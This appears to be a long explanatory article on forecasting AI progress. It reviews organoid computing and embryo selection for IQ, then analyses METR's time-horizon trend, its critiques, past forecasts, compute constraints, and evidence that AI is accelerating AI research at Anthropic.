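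In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1 for about $35,000. The self-contained device keeps neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to organoids of about 10,000 neurons, which typically last around 100 days. In a 2023 experiment at Indiana University, an organoid helped identify which of eight people was speaking, and accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training. The organoid did only part of this task, since an ordinary computer program interpreted its activity.

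Size is one obstacle. The *Pong* cultures had roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, and the CL1 is no larger, so there is no growth trend to extend. In 2023 Thomas Hartung and colleagues, who promote "organoid intelligence", proposed enlarging organoids from about 50,000 cells to 10 million, which is still less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

Brain organoids can't keep growing because they have no blood supply. Oxygen spreads only a fraction of a millimetre through living tissue, so the centre of a large organoid dies. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford avoided this by transplanting human organoids into newborn rats, whose blood vessels grew into the organoids. The transplanted tissue grew to fill about a third of one side of the rat's brain, and some of its neurons responded when the researchers moved the rat's whiskers. Outside an animal, engineers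 would have to build a network of working blood vessels, and nobody has done this for a large piece of brain tissue.

Training may be harder still. When engineers train an artificial neural network, a program calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the error. No one can do that with living neurons, and rewarding a culture of neurons with regular signals is a crude substitute. A human brain also takes many years to learn through its body and from other people. A trained culture eventually dies, and engineers can't copy what it has learned into the next one the way they can copy software.

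### Selecting embryos

The remaining route is to make people more intelligent, in the hope that they would solve problems faster, including how to design intelligent machines. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA, and a statistical predictor can estimate its future IQ from thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

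In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of two embryos would raise IQ by 4.2 points on average. The gain would be 11.5 points for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of 100, and 24.3 for the best of 1,000, so each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before.

These figures assume a much better predictor than anyone has. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a predictor's correlation with IQ is r, the expected gain is roughly

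gain = i × 15 × r / √2

where i is the average lead of the best embryo, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The √2 appears because brothers and sisters differ less genetically than strangers do. Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to a predictor that explains half of the variation in IQ, so that r² is 0.5.

| Variation explained (r²) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
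|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 16% | 2.4 points | 6.5 points | 10.6 points |
| 50% | 4.2 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos with the predictors then available, close to the table's first row. They also tested a predictor of height, which is easier to predict than IQ, on 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven families. In 2025 the company Herasight reported an IQ predictor that explains about 16% of the variation. Predictors often work less well for comparing siblings, because some of their apparent accuracy reflects differences in upbringing between families. They also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants. Many couples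 also have fewer than ten embryos, and not all of those would lead to a birth.

Even a modest rise in a group's average IQ could matter, because a gain of 6.5 points would roughly quadruple the number of people scoring above 145. But only a small fraction of births involve in vitro fertilisation, so the effect on the number of scientists would be small unless the practice became common.

It would also be slow. By Cotra's figure of 32 years to peak productivity, a child born in 2028 would do their best work around 2060, and better DNA tests cannot shorten that delay.

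Shulman and Bostrom described a way to fit several generations of selection into a few years. Scientists would turn cells from the embryos with the highest predicted IQ into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and select again. They estimated a gain of at most 65 IQ points after five rounds and 130 after ten, far outside the range in which anyone has tested such predictions. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but they haven't done the same with humans. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made human eggs using the DNA of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the method worked, the children would need decades to grow up and learn.

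### Which requirements have a trend?

Trends can be used to forecast when a requirement will be met only if someone has measured progress on it over time. As in Sandberg's model, each route becomes possible only once its slowest requirement is met, so if one requirement depends on a discovery, the trends in the others give at best an earliest date. Embryo selection is the only route that already works in a weak form without a discovery, and it has the longest fixed delay.

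| Route | Requirements with a measured trend | Requirements that need a discovery | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Cost per mapped neuron; neurons recorded at once; price of computing | How to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules; which details matter; how connections change with learning | Weeks or more to prepare tissue, years to image it |
| Laboratory-grown tissue | None with a long record; the *Pong* cultures of 2022 and the device of 2025 are about the same size | A blood supply for large tissue; an effective way to train it | Months for neurons to mature |
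| One round of embryo selection | Accuracy of genetic predictors, which improves as studies include more people | None for small gains | About 30 years |
| Repeated embryo selection | Accuracy of genetic predictors | Healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells; evidence that predictions hold far outside the normal range | About 30 years, plus the rounds of selection |

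## Are AI capabilities growing exponentially now?

The best known of several metrics for AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit research group, introduced it in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models had reached about 27 hours. By this metric, AI capabilities have grown exponentially since 2019, and at a faster rate since about 2024. Critics dispute whether this growth will last, how well METR measures time horizons, and how relevant they are to ordinary work.

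### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files contains a certain kind of program, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

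METR estimates a model's horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For the first version, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.
2. The AI model attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

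The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was roughly a fifth of the horizon for 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a five-hour horizon would then complete about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. This curve is logistic, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't imply that progress over time follows an S-curve.

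To find the trend, METR takes the models that were the best when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

ln h = a + b · (release date)

The doubling time is 0.69/b. The line fits closely, accounting for 98% of the variation in the logarithm.

The metric measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's 50% chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its two-hour horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

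### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, up from 14 such tasks in the old set. The new set lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring largely the same models.

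Models soon outgrew this set too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR then warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Few tasks remained that the best models couldn't do, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

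METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. It reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
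| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, longer tasks | Recent public models | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

The fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is good evidence that the growth rate rose, but not that it is still rising. METR's estimates for models since 2024 were already between 89 and 109 days in January 2026, so the November figure doesn't show faster growth. These numbers best fit a growth rate that rose around 2024 and has since stayed near tenfold a year.

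A cruder calculation gives slightly slower growth. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Starting instead from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May would suggest even slower growth. But METR changed the tasks in between, so these endpoints are less reliable than a line fitted to many models on the same tasks.

### Epoch AI's test for a rising growth rate

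In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration on more than one metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four:

- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs with five attempts and no outside tools

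The second metric needs some explanation. AI models reach top marks on most tests within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests together by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so the fit can place all 179 models on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test. Nothing in the formula involves dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year.

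Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. The time horizon was already in logarithms, so a straight line meant exponential growth. Epoch AI compared the curves by hindcasting, mainly by how well each predicted the next six months of data.

Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of a speed-up. On those three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and another to all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On the fourth metric, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools may not suit recent training methods, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

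Two straight lines imply a single rise in the growth rate followed by steady exponential growth, while a hyperbola implies a rate that keeps rising. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test didn't show which description is right. OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index hints at further acceleration. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI's AI agents now complete 46% of short research tasks on their own* (2026). The difference is small, and the two figures cover different periods and models.

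### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit put it far in the future.

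The leading models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes. The fitted curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so it implies a ceiling between three and four hours.

The two groups disagreed mainly because they measured errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised the squared error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for every model. It misses GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by about one minute, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by about 35 minutes. After squaring, the later model's error counts about 1,000 times as much. A fit in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the handful of models released in 2025, and very little on those from the previous six years. In a logarithmic fit, a 20% miss counts the same for every model.

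Fitting a curve to raw minutes suits a forecaster who cares about the size of errors today, but one who wants to know whether a growth rate is falling needs to fit the logarithm, because a constant percentage rate is a straight line only on that scale. The logistic curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its line to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable.

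Growth in the leading time horizon appeared to slow in late 2025, but the measurements are far too imprecise to establish that it did. The horizon doubled about every four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5 in August. It then grew by only a quarter in the three and a half months to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling time of more than ten months. METR's 95% range for that last model ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

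Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model with two S-curves:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the ability of the basic language model and R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both follow logistic curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so rapid gains in reasoning can hide a slowdown in the basic models. The fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for basic models and in June 2026 for reasoning.

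The three researchers proved more generally that if several evenly spaced S-curves multiply together, the total grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each one levels off, and finally stops. For example, three components that each grow at 20% a year, compounded continuously, give total growth of 60% a year. That falls to 40% when the first levels off, to 20% after the second, and to zero after the third, unless someone finds a fourth. Transistor density kept growing through a similar series of S-curves because new technologies kept arriving.

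Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They considered continued exponential growth plausible.

Later models quickly exceeded the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. METR published that figure, which was already above the ceiling, in December 2025, two months before the preprint appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about three times the ceiling within a month of the preprint's release. Wagenvoort's simulated fits also typically set the ceiling too low.

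The two-component model is harder to reject because it allowed for growth in reasoning well into 2026. But it places the inflection point for reasoning in June, after which that component could at most double, so a few more months of tenfold annual growth would contradict this model too. That wouldn't refute the general argument, because someone could always fit a new pair of S-curves with later inflection points. METR avoids such fits because the data aren't yet sufficient to estimate a ceiling.

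### How reliable are the human times?

The time horizon depends on how long people take to complete tasks, which METR measures imperfectly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in late November 2026, the blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis to account for this uncertainty. METR's method ignores failed human attempts and treats the average successful time as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

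Multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace.

An error that changes with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. METR would then underestimate both the newest models' time horizons and the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

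In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis published in October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with human time for very short and for long tasks, but hardly changed for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Their version was also more accurate than METR's at predicting results it had not been fitted to.

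A tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the growth in those two years required only small gains in ability, while each doubling since has required a larger one. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself, because their model does not use release dates.

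Critics also objected that too few tasks decided the result. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for models in 2025, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train on for commercial reasons. METR's larger sets of tasks partly fix the small sample, but they can't remove the bias from training, since a company that trains on similar work will improve faster on METR's tasks than on others.

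### Does capability have a natural scale?

Gregory Lewis, another critic of the METR plot, argues more fundamentally that a test can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in capability, or the reverse. If test results only rank models, they can't show how fast AI is progressing or whether progress is speeding up, because both depend on how someone chooses to space the scale.

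The capabilities index shows how much depends on the spacing. Ho and colleagues found that it predicts METR's time horizons fairly well through the formula

h = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58).

When C rises by 0.55 a year, h grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, which means it doubles about every four months. The same progress is therefore linear in C and exponential in h, and neither scale is the correct one.

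METR would reply that hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. An employer can pay for an hour of work, but not for a unit of C. This makes the time horizon much more useful than an arbitrary score. But hours measure how long people take, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that a longer task isn't always harder. The claim that METR's time horizon has grown exponentially has a clear meaning and is supported by METR's data, but it isn't clear what it would mean for capability in general to grow exponentially.

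The best fits in Epoch AI's test suggest that the trend sped up abruptly when reasoning models arrived, a finding that depends less on the choice of scale. Smoothly stretching an axis can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sudden corner, so an abrupt speed-up would appear on any smooth scale. However, the data are too scattered to rule out a gradual bend, which a different scale could straighten.

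### Checkable and open-ended work

A computer can score the answers to all of METR's main tasks, and to the programming and mathematics problems AI companies use to train their models by trial and error. Progress may be much faster on such work than on work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

METR had looked for this gap from the beginning. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But the models of 2025 improved at a similar pace on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one.

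METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends there, but the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

The November 2026 update added tasks that require more judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on work that is hard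 to score.

In late 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them led its capabilities index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

How easy a task is to check may not fully explain how well AI does on it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an attempt to predict which METR tasks are hard for AI from properties such as checkability. An AI model graded the tasks on each property, but no simple combination of the properties explained the results well. However, all of METR's tasks are checkable to some degree, so the analysis can't show how models would do on tasks that aren't.

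### OpenAI's internal tasks

AI companies can also measure how often models complete the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates the success of its coding agents, which are models that carry out programming work on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

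Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, 35% when launching a training run, and 25% when writing software to run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

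In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these results to argue that METR's trend is misleading. Naam compared horizons at 80% success. For the same models, horizons projected from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as a similar figure from Google. For the leading models of September 2026, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam added that the internal horizon was growing much more slowly than METR's trend implied.

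The two metrics use the same unit but measure different things:

- METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR confirmed that people could complete them. OpenAI's are whatever its staff gave to agents, which may include unclear or impossible requests.
- METR times people who are new to the material. OpenAI's staff know their own projects well.
- METR gives every model the same tasks. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved.

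Using 80% success magnifies the first difference. Suppose a model has METR horizons of five hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. If it also fails 15% of tasks at every length because nobody could complete them as described, then by METR's formula its 50% horizon falls to 3.3 hours and its 80% horizon falls to 12 minutes. If 20% of tasks are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

OpenAI's data show faster growth at a 50% success rate than at 80%. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Naam's finding of slow growth therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated far outside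 the range of the data.

The projected 26.7 hours also looks too high. METR's November estimate of the best public models' time horizon was up to 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it would be between five and six hours.

METR's estimate of 27 hours at 50% success is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Much of that gap could come from whose hours each group counts. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, one would expect a gap of about this size.

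Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean an agent can reliably take over 27 hours of an employee's work. The evidence that growth is slower in real work is much weaker. Doubling every five months is still exponential growth, at more than fivefold a year. Seven months of data on a changing mix of tasks is also not enough to distinguish that rate from METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

### How recent forecasts turned out

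Several forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 can now be checked, including two simple ones from the original METR paper. Starting from about an hour in March 2025, the time horizon would have reached about 7 hours in November 2026 if it had doubled every seven months, the long-run rate, and 32 hours if it had doubled every four months, the faster rate METR had noticed in 2024. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, so the four-month rate gave the better forecast, even though it came from a shorter and noisier trend.

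The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, one of them doubted that any model that year would reach eight times that. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at 27 minutes, so the forecast was too high by a factor of nine, or about eleven months of growth at the current pace. The 80% horizon was an unusually harsh test, though, because Opus 4.5 had roughly doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon.

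Cotra seemed at first to have erred in the other direction. In January 2026, she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, a forecast she revisited in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. A month later, a model had already reached about 12 hours. By November, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Around the end of 2025, about a dozen METR staff had given, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32.

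*METR Time Horizons* measured growth of about tenfold a year in early 2026 and predicted that it would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate was still tenfold a year.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend | March 2025 | About 7 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
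| METR's 2024 trend | March 2025 | About 32 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | 2025 | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes |
| *AI 2027*, score on a test of software repairs | 2025 | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| METR staff | Around the end of 2025 | 68% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026, 29% of passing 32 | Up to 27 hours by November |
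| Cotra | January 2026 | About 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November |
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | February 2026 | Ceiling of 3 to 4 hours (implied) | Already passed |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | No slowdown by November 2026 |

Forecasters who extended the recent growth rate were more accurate than those who expected growth to keep accelerating or to level off soon. But this comparison covers only a few well-known forecasts, most of them about one metric, and extrapolation always does well when growth is steady.

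The effect of AI on AI research surprised people more. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up this research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

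## What could flatten or steepen the AI trend?

The best public models' time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, thanks to more computation, more money and better training methods. A shortage of any of these could flatten the trend. It could also get steeper, because AI models now do part of the research that improves them.

### Computation, electricity and money

Anthropic's models of 2026 needed less computation than many outsiders assumed. According to a Chinese report, *Anthropic Publishes Its Loss Curves in a Rare Move* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. GPT-4.5, a weaker model from early 2025, took more than 10^26 FLOP, so much of the gain since then must come from better methods. Extending the trend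 in the largest training runs gives an estimate of 10^27 FLOP for late 2026, which is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's models.

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow in 2030. The last two columns show how long it would take to reach that size if training runs grew 3.6-fold a year.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Years to reach it from 10^26 | Years from 10^27 |
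|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Electricity is the tightest of these constraints, and it would stop the growth of single training runs between about 2030 and 2032. Each estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, or nearly two years of growth. Public human-written text may run out sooner. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

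Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. The four largest American cloud and internet companies were planning to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres, up from about $400 billion in 2025. The planned investment is about 0.5% of world output. If investment kept growing by 60% a year, it would pass 5% in 2031.

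Money could run short well before electricity if investors stopped expecting a return. Other trends have ended because the commercial will to continue them was lost. So far, AI sales have grown even faster than investment. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

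That looks like a rising growth rate, but it can happen without any single company's growth speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $5 billion and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. The combined rate rises because the faster company makes up more of the total. It can approach 10-fold but never exceed it, and it will fall if the faster company slows down.

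### If computing growth slows

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and colleagues modelled what slower growth in computing would do to the time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on training computation and on the efficiency of algorithms, and that researchers need computation to find better algorithms. In simplified form,

growth of horizon = a · (growth of computation + growth of efficiency)

growth of efficiency = b · growth of computation

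where a and b are constants. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

growth of horizon = a · (1 + b) · growth of computation.

If the growth rate of computation halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that had been growing tenfold a year would then grow 3.2-fold a year, the square root of ten. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in August 2030 instead of autumn 2028. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, Whitfill and colleagues projected that a one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicted.

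The model is based on data from 2019 to 2025, when both computation and time horizons grew at steady rates. That steady growth can't show that time horizons depend entirely on computation. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up research without more computation, which evidence from inside Anthropic now challenges.

### When reinforcement learning fills the budget

Epoch AI linked the earlier speed-up in AI progress to reasoning models. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program rewards successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again once this training used a sizeable share of the computing budget.

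Suppose a developer's total training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and the part used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 2.8% after one year, 7.7% after two, 21% after three and 60% after four. Its computation can't grow tenfold again in the fifth year, because that would exceed the developer's total training computation. From then on it can grow only about as fast as the total.

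For this to slow overall progress, nothing else must speed up at the same time. At OpenAI, something else apparently did. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives measurements of the company's basic models before reinforcement learning. The metric is log-perplexity, also called loss:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in a test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki tests the models on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model had a loss of about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 40% to 47%.

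Nearly all of that improvement came late. According to the newsletter thezvi, the base model behind GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 therefore came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning, and its base models started improving again in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' S-curve for base models, which has its inflection point in November 2024.

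Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. The test also contains little text. Even so, a forecaster who tracked only reinforcement learning would have missed another source of growth.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence for a steeper trend comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the history of training efficiency, computing use, headcount and surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group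 says*.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, model scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup.

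This result depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Without them, the data could also fit a single jump when the Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at the old pace. That may be why METR's time horizons, which cover public models, show no clear speed-up after 2024.

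Ord made the strongest objection to the estimate. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for this, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left in the public version, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

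Whether progress is "twice" as fast also depends on the index used to measure it. As Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no scale of AI capability has equal units, so the same speed-up could look larger or smaller on a different scale.

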